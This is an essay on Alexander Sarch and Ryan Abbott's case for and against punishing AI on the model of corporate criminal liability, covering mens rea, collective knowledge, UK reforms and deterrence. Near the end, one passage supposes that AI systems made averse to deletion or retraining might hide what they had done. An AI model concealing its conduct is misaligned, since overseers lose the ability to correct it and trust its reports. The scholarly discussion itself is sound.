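# Corporate criminal liability as a model for punishing AI in the work of Alexander Sarch

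## The question of AI punishment and how companies are convicted

Criminal courts in the United States and the United Kingdom mostly try people, but they also convict companies. A company has no brain in which to form an intention, so courts treat the acts and mental states of certain people who work for it as its own. They usually punish the company with a fine, since it cannot go to prison. Since at least 2010, legal scholars have asked whether courts could treat an AI system in a similar way.

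Alexander Sarch, a professor of law at the University of Surrey, writes on criminal culpability, mental states and corporate crime. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he and Ryan Abbott, a colleague at Surrey, argue that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, much of it drawn from the law on companies, but that this case does not justify doing it. Punishing AI would take radical legal changes, and they think modest changes to the criminal law on people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with the problem better. Abbott came to the same conclusion in a chapter of the same name in his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), and the abstract of the article's 2024 reprint repeats the original conclusion word for word.

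### Hard AI Crime

Most harm done with AI raises no new question for criminal law. Someone who builds a program to steal bank details is a thief using a tool. Abbott and Sarch expect almost all crimes involving AI to be like this. They focus on the rest, which they call Hard AI Crime, where an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. Sometimes thousands of people have contributed to a system over many years, and no court could practicably trace the harm back to any of them. Sometimes people did make mistakes, but ones too slight for a sensible legislature to criminalise. Abbott and Sarch largely leave aside computer viruses whose authors stay anonymous, because in those cases a guilty person exists but the police cannot find them.

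Their main example is based on a real program, Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy goods from an online marketplace for display in a Swiss gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. In the real case, the artists knew roughly what they were sending the program to do.

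Abbott and Sarch then imagine a "Harvard Automated Shopper", which buys class materials for new students. Its training data include online discussions of engineering projects, from which it unforeseeably learns to buy radioactive material on the dark web and have it shipped to student housing, and students die as a result. Both the programmers and Harvard, which bought and used the system, had lawful aims and took reasonable care.

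A prosecutor would have few options for charging a human. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person can be guilty of a crime committed through someone else. For example, an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty, and the child is not. But the adult must intend the crime or at least know that it will happen, and nobody behind the shopper did. Nobody was reckless either, because recklessness requires being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. Negligence requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger and guarded against it, but in this case no reasonable person would have.

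That leaves constructive liability, under which a person who commits a lesser crime can be convicted of a graver one because of the harm that results. A burglar who breaks into a house he believes to be empty, and startles the owner into a fatal heart attack, may be guilty of felony murder even though he never foresaw a death. The shopper's programmers committed no lesser crime on which to base a graver charge. Parliament or Congress could create an offence of developing a system that might foreseeably cause some kind of serious harm. Abbott and Sarch reject this because every technology carries some risk of harm, and most early developers of the internet would have been guilty.

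Much depends on the word "unforeseeably". Once one shopping program has bought radioactive material, the makers of the next one can hardly claim that such a purchase was unforeseeable, and they could be found negligent in the ordinary way. For any given type of accident, then, there are probably fewer cases of Hard AI Crime as experience accumulates. The category would not vanish, because new types of accident keep occurring and experience does not remove the difficulty of tracing harm through thousands of contributors.

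### How courts convict companies

Most serious offences require a particular mental state, or mens rea, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Courts in the United States usually attribute one to a company through respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a rule from civil law. If an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job, and at least partly to further the company's business, that person's mental state counts as the company's.

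The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). For most of the relevant period, the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to give one Detroit dealer an effective rate of 18 cents to keep him from shipping his sugar by water. The railroad collected the full rate and then refunded the difference. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime and treated the acts of a railroad's employees within the scope of their work as also the acts of the railroad. A jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, on six counts. The fines totaled $6,000 for Pomeroy and $108,000 for the railroad.

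The railroad's lawyers objected that a fine on a company takes money from shareholders who have done nothing wrong, and that neither the directors nor the shareholders had authorised any crime. The Court affirmed the conviction. In civil cases, companies already had to pay for wrongs their agents committed in the course of their work, even against express orders, and the justices saw themselves as going "only a step farther". The railroad had given its managers authority to set rates and had profited from the deal, so a court could attribute their "knowledge and purposes" to the company. The justices also had a practical reason, since prosecuting individuals alone had not stopped the rebates. They accepted that a company by its nature cannot commit some crimes, but did not say which.

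(The report of the case begins at page 481 of volume 212 of the *United States Reports*. Abbott and Sarch's footnote gives page 509, which belongs to a companion case of the same day, the US Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company* (1909). That was a government appeal after a lower court had upheld an objection to the indictment, so it is not the conviction they have in mind.)

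Under respondeat superior, even a junior employee's crime can be enough to convict a company. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has a narrower version, which attributes only the mental states of high corporate officials to the company.

British law was narrower still for most of the twentieth century. Under the identification doctrine, a company was guilty only if the offender was senior enough to be its "directing mind and will". Parliament loosened this rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which extended a company's liability to the crimes of its senior managers. The law firm CMS notes in its briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the change covered only listed economic offences, such as fraud and false accounting.

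Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June 2026, removed the limit. A company or partnership now commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. Some conduct that takes place wholly abroad is exempt. As a commentary on Mondaq explains, a prosecutor need not show that the company authorised the conduct or knew about it, and the old judge-made doctrine survives as a separate route to conviction. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a good compliance programme is no defence.

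Sarch (2026), in *Corporate criminal law in the UK has massively changed this week*, observed in April, when the Act received Royal Assent, that the UK had gone from unusually narrow corporate liability to unusually broad within four years. Unlike the American rule, the new rule does not require that the manager meant to benefit the company, so a court could convict a company of a crime of which it was the main victim. Sarch thought that even a manager's drink driving on the job could make the company liable. That conclusion may be hasty, because on Mondaq's reading the conduct must be of a type that the manager had general authority to carry out, or that someone in the post would ordinarily carry out. Much will depend on how courts read "scope of authority". Sarch also wondered whether companies would respond with costly new compliance measures and closer monitoring of senior staff, perhaps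 even off the clock.

The British reforms help Abbott and Sarch by showing that legislatures can redraw the rule for attributing crimes to companies, which makes it at least less strange to imagine such a rule for AI. The rule changed on 29 June 2026 even though nothing about the companies' minds did. But all of these rules start from a human being who committed the offence. In 1909 the Court took purposes that Pomeroy and his superior had and counted them as the railroad's. No human committed the offence in the Harvard shopper example, so a court would have no such purposes to attribute to the AI.

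### Earlier comparisons between companies and AI

Gabriel Hallevy, perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, did not regard this as an obstacle. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models of liability. In one, a person commits a crime by means of an AI, much as the adult does by means of the five-year-old. In another, a programmer or user is liable for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. In the third, direct liability, the AI itself is the offender. Hallevy argued that a court may convict any entity that meets every element of an offence, external and internal, whether it is a human being, a company or an AI. He saw "no substantive legal difference" between convicting companies and convicting AI. But his opponents dispute whether an AI can meet the internal element.

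Ying Hu made a more philosophical case in two works of 2018 and 2019, which Abbott and Sarch discuss. She would allow criminal liability only for a robot that can make nontrivial moral decisions, can communicate them to people and is allowed to act without immediate human supervision. In her view, such a robot's "moral algorithms" do the same job as a company's internal decision structure, so acts that follow from them are the robot's own intentional acts. If there is reason to treat companies as moral agents, she argues, there is reason to treat sophisticated robots the same way. Anyone who doubts that companies are moral agents can reject the premise of this argument.

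Abbott and Sarch claim only that an AI might be legally culpable, meaning that its conduct shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. Legal culpability can differ from moral blameworthiness. Someone who steals from good motives may deserve little moral blame but is still a thief in law, because criminal law needs clear lines and there is good reason to limit inquiry into people's motives. So the AI in their argument need not be a moral agent or conscious, and they expressly leave conscious machines out of the discussion.

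Sarch had worked out much of this approach for companies in a book chapter of the same year, *Skepticism About Corporate Punishment Revisited* (Sarch 2019). The chapter starts with societies that imposed liability on inanimate objects. In medieval England, an object that killed someone, even a tree from which a man had fallen, became a "deodand", an accursed thing that its owner had to forfeit. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler has suggested that punishing companies repeats this mistake, and that some people hate a company as others once hated the wheel of a cart that had run someone over. Sarch grants that forfeiture was not quite punishment but thinks it came close enough to make the comparison uncomfortable.

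In reply, he addresses two objections. The eligibility challenge is that companies are not the kind of thing a court can punish, and the reducibility challenge is that a company's guilt is always really the guilt of people. Against the first, he argues that a company, unlike a cart wheel, gathers information, shares it among its members and reaches decisions, and can thereby show too little regard for legally protected interests. Against the second, he argues that a sound system of criminal law will leave some individual failings unpunished, and that a company is more than a list of its members, since its procedures, customs and priorities can also be at fault. He also considers the complaint that convicting a company means telling a lie about it. He answers that a legal fiction is not necessarily a lie and that some fictions are worth having.

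Sarch concentrates on large publicly held companies because their deliberation is the most sophisticated, which makes the case for punishing them the strongest. In a note he adds that his arguments depend more on how complex an entity's information-sharing and decision-making are than on its legal form. He had partnerships and closely held firms in mind, but if legal form matters less, the same arguments might extend to entities that are not made up of people. Sarch and Abbott test the arguments on AI in their article, beginning with the same two challenges.

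### Three tests for a justified punishment

Abbott and Sarch take their definition of punishment from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Punishment is, roughly, an unpleasant consequence that a legal authority deliberately imposes on an offender for breaking a legal rule. It follows a conviction, so the Swiss police did not punish Random Darknet Shopper when they seized it. Abbott and Sarch then ask whether a punishment has enough benefits, whether it respects certain limits of justice, and whether some alternative would be better.

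The main benefit would be preventing harm. Convicting the Harvard shopper would presumably not deter other shopping programs, since their makers do not design them to respond to criminal penalties, but it might deter people. If a court could order an AI destroyed, its developers and owners would have a reason to take care beforehand, because they could lose whatever it earned them. This incentive seems weakest in the cases that Abbott and Sarch care about, because developers who could not reasonably have foreseen a danger would not know what to guard against. They could only test more widely or build less. Abbott and Sarch also count victims' sense of vindication as a possible benefit, but they are wary of it, because a popular demand for revenge does not make revenge just and a conviction could spread the belief that AI is an actor on a par with human beings.

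The limits of justice concern desert and eligibility. A court must not punish anyone more than their culpability deserves, which is why it would be wrong to execute a jaywalker even if doing so saved lives by deterring others. The defendant must also be capable of culpability, a requirement that underlies the defences of infancy and insanity. Abbott and Sarch make most of their comparison with companies when discussing these limits, and use it to argue that neither rules out punishing AI.

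Punishing AI must also be compared with the alternatives, which include civil liability, licensing, industry standards and doing nothing. Criminal punishment is the harshest measure a state has, and many theorists hold that it should be the last resort. Abbott and Sarch judge that punishing AI fails this comparison, because less disruptive changes to the law can bring substantially the same benefits.

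## Finding a guilty mind in a company or an AI

To convict the Harvard shopper of a serious crime, a jury would normally have to find that the program had the mental state the offence requires. Abbott and Sarch divide the eligibility challenge into a narrow objection and a broad one. The narrow objection is that a machine has no mental states, so it can never satisfy a mens rea requirement. Convicting it anyway would breach the principle of legality, which requires the prosecution to prove every element of the offence. The broad objection is that an AI cannot deliberate or weigh reasons, so it cannot be culpable at all.

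In both objections, Abbott and Sarch worry that convicting something incapable of guilt could damage the rule of law and public trust in the courts. They are not concerned about fairness to the machine, because they take AI to have no consciousness or well-being and so see no reason to think it has a claim not to suffer more than it deserves.

### Borrowing a mental state from a person

Respondeat superior answers the narrow objection for companies by attributing an employee's mental state to the company. This is a fiction, but Abbott and Sarch doubt that it violates the principle of legality, since the rule is well known and companies can plan for it. A court could similarly attribute the mental states of an AI's developers, owners or users to the AI.

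Imputing a person's mental state to an AI might work for Random Darknet Shopper, whose makers knew roughly what it might buy. But if their state of mind was culpable, a prosecutor could charge them, and convicting the program as well would add little. By contrast, nobody behind the Harvard shopper had a guilty mental state to impute. Unlike a company, which consists of people, an AI may not come with what Abbott and Sarch call "a ready supply of identifiable human actors".

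Respondeat superior is therefore available mainly in cases where it isn't needed. Abbott and Sarch accept this and regard the doctrine as a partial answer to the eligibility challenge, probably an inadequate one for Hard AI Crime.

### Adding up what employees know

Companies sometimes present a similar difficulty, even though they are made up of people. Diamantis points out in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* that respondeat superior requires a prosecutor to find one employee who had all the relevant knowledge. In a large company, that knowledge may be scattered among employees. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) gives the example of a company that makes a false statement to the government, although neither of the employees involved knowingly made one.

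The collective knowledge doctrine fills this gap by treating the company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what different employees knew. A federal appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work. Yet courts have used the doctrine only sporadically, according to Covington, and Diamantis describes widespread scepticism about it. If one employee knows the reporting rule, another knows about the withdrawals, and they never speak, the bank seems careless rather than knowing.

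Sarch defends a narrower version, which rests on the theory of imputation in his book *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), a work mainly about people who avoid learning the truth. Agule explains the theory in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* through the case of Charles Jewell, who agreed to drive a stranger's car from Tijuana into the United States for money. Jewell suspected that something was wrong, looked the car over briefly and set off. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana behind the rear seat. Jewell had not known it was there, although the offence required knowledge.

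In Sarch's view, such a driver commits two wrongs. He recklessly takes the risk of carrying drugs, and he breaches a duty to make reasonable inquiries into a risk he is about to create. Both wrongs show disregard for the same legally protected interests, so Sarch thinks a court may consider them together. If the combination is at least as culpable as knowingly carrying the drugs, the law may treat the driver as if he had known. Not every case of wilful ignorance is that culpable, as Sarch had already argued in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2017). The cases that most plausibly are involve a driver who could easily have checked and had no good reason not to.

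The corporate counterpart of the driver is a senior manager who keeps employees from combining what they know. In the University of Surrey press release *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes*, Gould (2024) describes a company that sends a false report to a regulator. Several employees each know part of what would expose the report, but managers have prevented them from sharing it, so no individual has the full mens rea. Sarch would let a court combine the employees' knowledge into a guilty mind for the company, but only where senior management has demonstrably interfered with the flow of information to evade the law. A court therefore could not do this for the bank whose employees simply never spoke to each other.

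In *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*, Sarch (2024) argues that the UK's 2023 reform does too little about such managers. He would not respond by widening the offences of encouraging or assisting crime, because he thinks they are already too broad. He suggests instead that courts could read a narrow collective knowledge doctrine into section 196 of the 2023 Act, if they were willing to give effect to Parliament's wider aims, and that prosecutors should bring test cases.

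The 2026 Act probably does not close this gap. According to HSF Kramer's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 receives Royal Assent* (2026), it still applies to offences "committed by a senior manager", whereas Sarch's problem arises when the manager has arranged matters so that nobody commits the offence. Extending the rule to more offences does not seem to help if it still depends on an individual offender, though this is an inference from the wording rather than a court ruling. The gap may matter even more now, because a manager could use the same manoeuvre to shield a company from liability for an environmental or safety offence as well as for fraud. Sarch's proposed reading of section 196 might apply to the new provision, but this is also untested.

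Critics also question the underlying theory. Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, accepts that wilful ignorance can be as blameworthy as knowledge but denies that this makes it knowledge. Child distinguishes avoiding a hard decision about whether to break the law from knowingly deciding to break it, and would prefer legislators to write offences that describe the wrong accurately, as the UK has done with its corporate "failure to prevent" offences. Agule worries about fair notice, because a defendant who reads "knowingly" in a statute would not expect it to cover ignorance. He also thinks Sarch's way of combining wrongs may treat too many defendants as if they had knowledge. If Jewell had driven for hours, thinking several times that the car probably held drugs, his persistence might have made him as culpable as someone who knew, but it would seem wrong to convict him of acting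 knowingly.

Abbott and Sarch propose something similar for AI. If developers were reckless or negligent in designing, testing or producing a system that later caused harm, a court could treat the AI as if it had been reckless or negligent. No single person needs to have had the whole mental state for the crime, but someone must have been at fault, which was not the case in the Harvard example.

The proposal might cover some other Hard AI Crimes. Suppose the evidence showed that one of several thousand contributors had recklessly disabled a safety check, but not which one. A court could not convict any individual, but it could attribute that contributor's recklessness to the AI. Or suppose the developers were all careless in ways too slight to criminalise. A court could call the AI negligent, but negligence is not enough for most serious offences, and it would be strange to convict a machine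 for lapses that the legislature had chosen not to criminalise in people.

Even then, Sarch's theory fits AI less well than it fits companies. Jewell himself committed both wrongs that Sarch considers together. Managers who keep their staff ignorant are part of the company, which gives a court some reason to count their wrong as the company's. Because developers are not part of the program they write, a court would first need a reason to count their recklessness as the AI's, and equal culpability does not provide one.

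### Culpability of the entity's own

Abbott and Sarch's most speculative proposal is that an AI might be culpable in its own right, with a mental state that no human had. They base this on their view that legal culpability is insufficient regard for interests the law protects. Such disregard leads a person to make mistakes in recognising, weighing or responding to the legal reasons against an action. The law requires only that people act consistently with giving those interests proper weight.

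A company can fail to do this. Abbott and Sarch imagine a manufacturer that learns, through its employees, that dangerous waste from its factory is seeping into a town's drinking water. This is a legal reason to change what it does. If the company carries on as before, its conduct shows that its procedures for sharing information and making decisions did not give enough weight to the people drinking the water. They call this "paradigmatic criminal culpability". (Whether the company's reasoning is anything more than its members' reasoning is a separate dispute.)

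An AI might do something comparable by gathering information and choosing the most efficient means to a goal. If its makers have programmed it to take account of human interests and legal requirements, and it acts in a way that is inconsistent with doing so properly, Abbott and Sarch think the law could deem it culpable. This would answer the broad objection by treating the AI's information-processing as the functional equivalent of weighing reasons.

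The condition about programming excludes many systems. A version of the Harvard shopper built only to find suitable goods at low prices could not take account of students' safety, so it could hardly give their safety too little weight. A version that screened purchases for danger, and then bought the radioactive material because the price was good, would be a much better candidate. Oddly, developers who try to make a system considerate of people thereby make it eligible for conviction, while a less careful firm's cruder system escapes.

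Sarch's own account of culpability would also protect the shopper in some cases. Agule reports that *Criminally Ignorant* contains a "Principle of Lenity", under which an action shows only the disregard needed to explain why a rational and otherwise well-motivated person would do it. A person who had no idea that a parcel was radioactive might order it without disregarding anyone. A court would therefore have to decide what the shopper knew and what it was trying to do before finding it culpable.

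Abbott and Sarch draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention to explain how an AI could act with purpose. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian will steer to follow if the pedestrian moves, and will look for ways to make a collision more likely, whereas a driver who merely foresees a collision has no such tendency. A court could therefore examine whether an autonomous car was monitoring its surroundings for ways to make hitting a pedestrian more likely, and whether it was disposed to adjust its behaviour to do so. If so, it plausibly had the purpose of hitting the pedestrian, either as an end or as a means.

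Abbott and Sarch consider a car that has learned to reduce the shadows on the road, because fewer shadows improve its other measures of reliable driving. The car hits pedestrians because they cast shadows. Abbott and Sarch suspect that it hits them on purpose, not just knowingly, even though it has no interest in pedestrians as such. Someone who kills a relative for the inheritance does not want the death for its own sake either, and the law still counts the killing as purposeful. That seems right if the car adjusts its course to hit people. If it pursues some other manoeuvre that happens to reduce shadows and puts pedestrians in the way, the collision looks more like a side effect. A record of the crash alone might not be enough evidence to tell the two cases apart.

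The proposed test for knowledge is a cluster of dispositions. The law defines knowledge of a fact as practical certainty that it is true. An AI might count as knowing a fact if it answers yes when suitably asked whether the fact is practically certain, plans on that basis, and revises its plans on learning that the fact is doubtful. No single disposition is essential, but the AI must have enough of them. The test for recklessness would be similar, with awareness of a substantial risk in place of practical certainty.

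These tests give a mixed result for the Harvard shopper. The program presumably had the purpose of buying the material, since it sought out a seller and arranged delivery. It may also have known that the material was radioactive, if it would have cancelled the order on finding that the material was inert. It did nothing to make the students' deaths more likely, either as an end or as a means, so it had no purpose to kill. Recklessness about the deaths would depend on whether the program registered the risk to the students. A court might thus find the mens rea for unlawful possession but not for homicide.

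Abbott and Sarch say they are sketching possible approaches, not giving necessary and sufficient conditions. They warn that proving purpose would require extensive and technically difficult expert evidence, which could be prohibitively expensive. But elsewhere they suggest that an expert might only need to explain in broad terms how a type of system works and how it could have produced the behaviour, much as juries infer people's intentions from what they do. They also raise a problem about opaque systems. Suppose one car's code amounts to a rule to run over anyone who makes a rude gesture at it, while another car does the same because of machine-learned code that nobody can explain. It would be hard to justify punishing only the car with the legible rule.

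In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019), Bhargava and Velasquez argue that it is a mistake to reason from companies to AI, because companies consist of agents and act through them, while an AI does neither. Punishing a company may lead its shareholders to supervise its managers better, but an AI has no members to respond in this way. Bhargava and Velasquez also compare a racist company with a loan-approval program that a racist programmer wrote. The program would keep rejecting the same applicants if the programmer abandoned racism, but they argue that the company would change if all its members did.

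The contrast between the company and the loan program is slightly overstated, because written procedures can outlast the beliefs of the people who wrote them, at least for a while. But Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that a company nearly always has an excuse, because it can act only through its members and cannot refuse them, much like a person whose brain a neuroscientist has rewired. An autonomous AI would not have this excuse. They conclude that it may be easier to argue for an AI's responsibility directly than to establish a company's responsibility first and reason from there.

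Bhargava and Velasquez write about moral responsibility, so they do not refute a claim about legal culpability. Their point about composition still matters for the drinking-water example, where the company learned of the leak from people who could understand what poisoned water does. The example shows how the law might judge an entity by the way it handles information, but it gives no reason to think that a shopping program handles information in the relevant way. Abbott and Sarch need their behavioural tests to show that. Those tests draw little on the law on companies, so this part of their case is close to the direct argument that Bhargava and Velasquez recommend.

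Other scholars would stop looking for a machine's intentions. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way people do, and that requiring intention could leave harm done with AI outside the law. They would apply objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems. For example, the law might presume that these people and companies intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their conduct, or might require them to take reasonable care. Nobody in the Harvard case would be liable under either standard, because the harm was unforeseeable and everyone took care. Ayres and Balkin also mention strict liability, under which someone would be liable even in that case.

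### Offences that need no guilty mind

Abbott and Sarch also consider strict liability for the AI itself. A legislature could create offences that an AI commits by causing a certain kind of harm, so prosecutors would not have to prove mens rea. The usual objection to strict criminal liability is that it brands innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch think this objection is weaker when the defendant is not conscious and has no obvious claim to be spared undeserved punishment.

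Even a strict liability offence requires a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep, and on one standard account only bodily movements guided by conscious mental representations count as voluntary. If an AI has no mental states, it is unclear whether anything it does is voluntary, so the eligibility challenge also arises for strict liability offences.

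A legislature could abolish the guilty mind requirement for offences that only an AI can commit. Abbott and Sarch also describe a less drastic option. The Model Penal Code allows a conviction for an omission where the law imposes a duty to act, so a statute could impose a duty on AI systems to avoid certain kinds of harm, and a system that failed to do so would be guilty by omission. If the law required every shopping program to screen out radioactive material, a court could convict the Harvard shopper without finding that any person was at fault or that the program had a mind.

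This looks more like a drafting device than a solution. Almost any harmful act can be redescribed as a failure to avoid harm, and a legislature that did this for human defendants could punish a sleepwalker for failing to avoid knocking someone over. The device also doesn't answer the broad objection, because a statutory duty doesn't make an AI that cannot weigh reasons any more culpable. Abbott and Sarch acknowledge that criminal convictions convey condemnation because they usually follow culpable conduct, and that convicting machines without regard to culpability could weaken that message. Victims' sense of vindication, one of the benefits that was supposed to justify punishing AI, depends on that message.

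## Whether blame reduces to people, and who would bear the punishment

Even if a court could find that an AI had a guilty mind, a critic might say that the guilt belonged to its developers, owners or users, and that prosecutors should charge them instead. Sceptics about corporate crime first raised this objection, known as the reducibility challenge. When poor safety procedures lead to an oil spill, they point to the people who designed the checks, the employee who carried them out and the managers who pressed everyone to save money. If those faults seem too small to account for the disaster, a sceptic can usually find more among people less directly involved or further back in time.

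### The gaps that individual liability leaves

Abbott and Sarch reply that the law could trace every corporate wrong to individuals only by making crimes of very small failings, such as a momentary lapse of attention, a badly chosen priority or too little resistance to groupthink. The police would then need powers to investigate them, and those powers would be disturbingly invasive and open to abuse. A well-designed system therefore leaves "culpability deficits", where the punishable guilt of individuals falls short of the wrong done, and Abbott and Sarch think the law needs a concept of corporate guilt for this reason. They argue much the same about AI. Without a similar concept for AI, whenever a system caused harm, prosecutors would have to search its developer's internal affairs for the slightest negligence or failure to plan for some remote contingency.

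The idea adapts the "responsibility deficit" of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who were considering groups whose members are blamelessly ignorant or under heavy pressure. Abbott and Sarch acknowledge that excusing the members might just lower the total blame, leaving nothing for the group to answer for. In their own version, they avoid this problem by asking only what the law should criminalise.

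Still, a gap in liability does not by itself justify filling it. If a legislature has decided that a lapse does not merit punishment, compensation alone may be the right response to the resulting harm. Convicting the AI also might not spare its developer an invasive search, since experts might have to examine the code, training data and test results to establish what the system knew. But the argument does show that the sceptic cannot guarantee there will be a person to convict in every case.

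Abbott and Sarch call a harm practically irreducible when the contributors are too many or too remote for a court to untangle. In 2017, for example, more than 4,500 Microsoft employees contributed to open-source software on GitHub. They call a harm legally irreducible when the contributors' carelessness was too slight to criminalise. The argument about invasive policing fits legal irreducibility well but practical irreducibility less well, because in the practical case there may be a seriously guilty person whom the court cannot identify. The AI would then be punished in that person's place. This is close to the case of the anonymous virus writer, which Abbott and Sarch set aside as a problem of enforcement.

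They suspect that AI is harder to reduce to people than a company is, because a company consists of its agents, while an AI can act less predictably and more independently of its developers. They imagine two expert programmers whose separate contributions to a car's software interact in a way neither could have foreseen, causing the car to deliberately hit people in striped shirts. Presumably neither programmer is guilty of a crime.

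Unlike the oil spill, where many small faults added up, this case may involve no human fault at all. The harm does not reduce to anyone's guilt, but that alone cannot show that the car is guilty, because the same is true of accidents. The case against the car has to rest on the tests for purpose and knowledge that Abbott and Sarch propose.

Later scholarship on automated vehicles has applied their idea to negligence law, using the term "negligence failures" for cases in which the usual ingredients of negligence (risk-taking, awareness and foreseeability) do not identify a liable human. Someone who drives with faulty brakes knows roughly what may happen. The user of an automated car may know only that something might go wrong, which is true of every machine, and treating that as negligence would come close to strict liability. The law might also reward users for learning as little as possible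 about their cars. Singapore, France and the UK have responded with proposals or rules that change which humans are liable and for what, including immunity for some users and offences for producers who mislead them. One can therefore accept that such gaps exist without prosecuting the machine.

### Objections to corporate guilt itself

If companies are not proper defendants, they are a poor model for AI. Some philosophers accept that groups can be agents but deny that a large company is one. They cite Volkswagen, where managers directed engineers to fit diesel cars with devices that disguised their pollution during official tests. If "Volkswagen" means the managers and engineers behind the fraud, blaming it adds nothing to blaming them. If it means the whole workforce, most of its members, such as those who installed windscreens or served lunch, had no say in the fraud, so the workforce as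 a whole did not commit it.

Defenders of corporate agency have tried to explain what unites a company's workforce. Pettit suggests that employees commit themselves to standing behind what the company's spokespeople say. The sceptics reply that an electrician agrees to follow instructions about wiring in return for wages, but promises nothing about the company's emissions. They conclude that large companies are not moral agents. Because they think criminal guilt requires moral desert, they also conclude that courts should stop convicting these companies.

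Abbott and Sarch can reject that last step. They need only legal culpability, and a legislature can decide whose conduct counts as the company's, so it does not matter whether the windscreen fitter belongs to a moral agent. But the sceptics also object that a conviction communicates condemnation of an entity, or a workforce, that does not deserve it. The restriction to legal culpability helps less against this objection, because Abbott and Sarch themselves describe a conviction as official condemnation and count that among its benefits. If guilt does not require a moral agent, it is unclear how much condemnation a conviction can express.

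*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a student note in the *William and Mary Law Review*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Criminal law excuses people who act under duress because their will was not free, and the note argues that a company's will is never free because it always acts on someone else's will. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), managers told a purchasing agent not to join a boycott of a supplier. He joined it anyway out of personal pique, and the company was still criminally liable. The note argues for punishing only the individuals whose free choices led to the crime.

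Abbott and Sarch's restriction answers this objection only if legal culpability does not require free will. According to the note, American law does require it, which would mean that an AI without a mind could not be guilty even if no human controlled it. Calling the guilt "legal" does not settle this disagreement, which is about what criminal law is for.

The note also makes a practical argument that does not depend on free will. Executives who can let the company take the punishment have less reason to prevent the crime, and may even have it plead guilty to protect themselves. In 2020 the Californian energy company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The plea agreement limited its sentence to a fine of $3.5 million, though it paid far more in civil penalties and settlements. Three months later its equipment started another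 fire, which killed four people.

AI could give people and companies something else to blame. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of research on the public desire to punish AI, discuss "agency laundering", in which people or companies use an algorithm to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for. They think Air Canada tried this when its chatbot misled a customer. The airline lost the case and was held responsible for the chatbot's statements, as it would be for those on its website. Convicting an AI would not legally prevent a prosecutor from charging people as well, but it could make charging them seem less urgent.

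The note concedes that nobody intended the harm in some cases of corporate inaction, and it would leave those cases to civil law. Abbott and Sarch's main examples look much like them, so the two sides agree more about what to do than about the reasons for doing it.

### Deterring people and machines

Punishment is easier to justify if it prevents harm. The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that deterrence works only on agents who can see that their own choices resemble those for which others have been punished. Abbott and Sarch largely accept this for AI. They do not expect punishing an AI system to deter other AI systems from the same offence, so they look for a benefit in a broader kind of deterrence, which discourages anyone at all from wrongdoing. H.L.A. Hart made a related point against Jeremy Bentham, who thought it useless to punish people with severe mental illness because threats do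 not move them. Hart replied that punishing them might still make other people more law-abiding, whatever else was wrong with it.

In the same way, the threat of losing a profitable AI might make people more careful, though not about dangers they could not foresee. The effect could be stronger if the law required some systems to hold capital or passed the penalty on to the owner.

Abbott and Sarch wrote in 2019 that AI systems are not designed to be sensitive to criminal prohibitions and sanctions. That is now out of date for prohibitions. Language models can read a statute, work out whether a planned purchase would break it and act on the answer, and developers train many of them to refuse unlawful requests. Abbott and Sarch thought it comparatively easy to program a car never to run a red light, and harder to program it to run one only in unspecified emergencies. This is less of an obstacle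 for a system that can interpret loosely worded rules. Such a system could also detect that its plan resembled one for which a court had condemned another AI, which is much of what Asaro said was missing.

A shopping program that declines to buy radioactive material because its training disfavours illegal purchases would presumably decline even if no court had ever convicted an AI. Punishment would add something only if the prospect of deletion or retraining gave the program a further reason to comply. Ungless and colleagues report the worry that giving it such a reason would mean building systems averse to punishment, which raises the question of artificial suffering. It might also encourage those systems to hide what they had done. Abbott and Sarch considered a system that adapts its behaviour after a conviction, but suspected that programming it to obey the law in the first place would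 work better. That still seems right. Their premise therefore still holds for most systems as a claim about punishment, though no longer as a claim about law.

### Public blame and its costs

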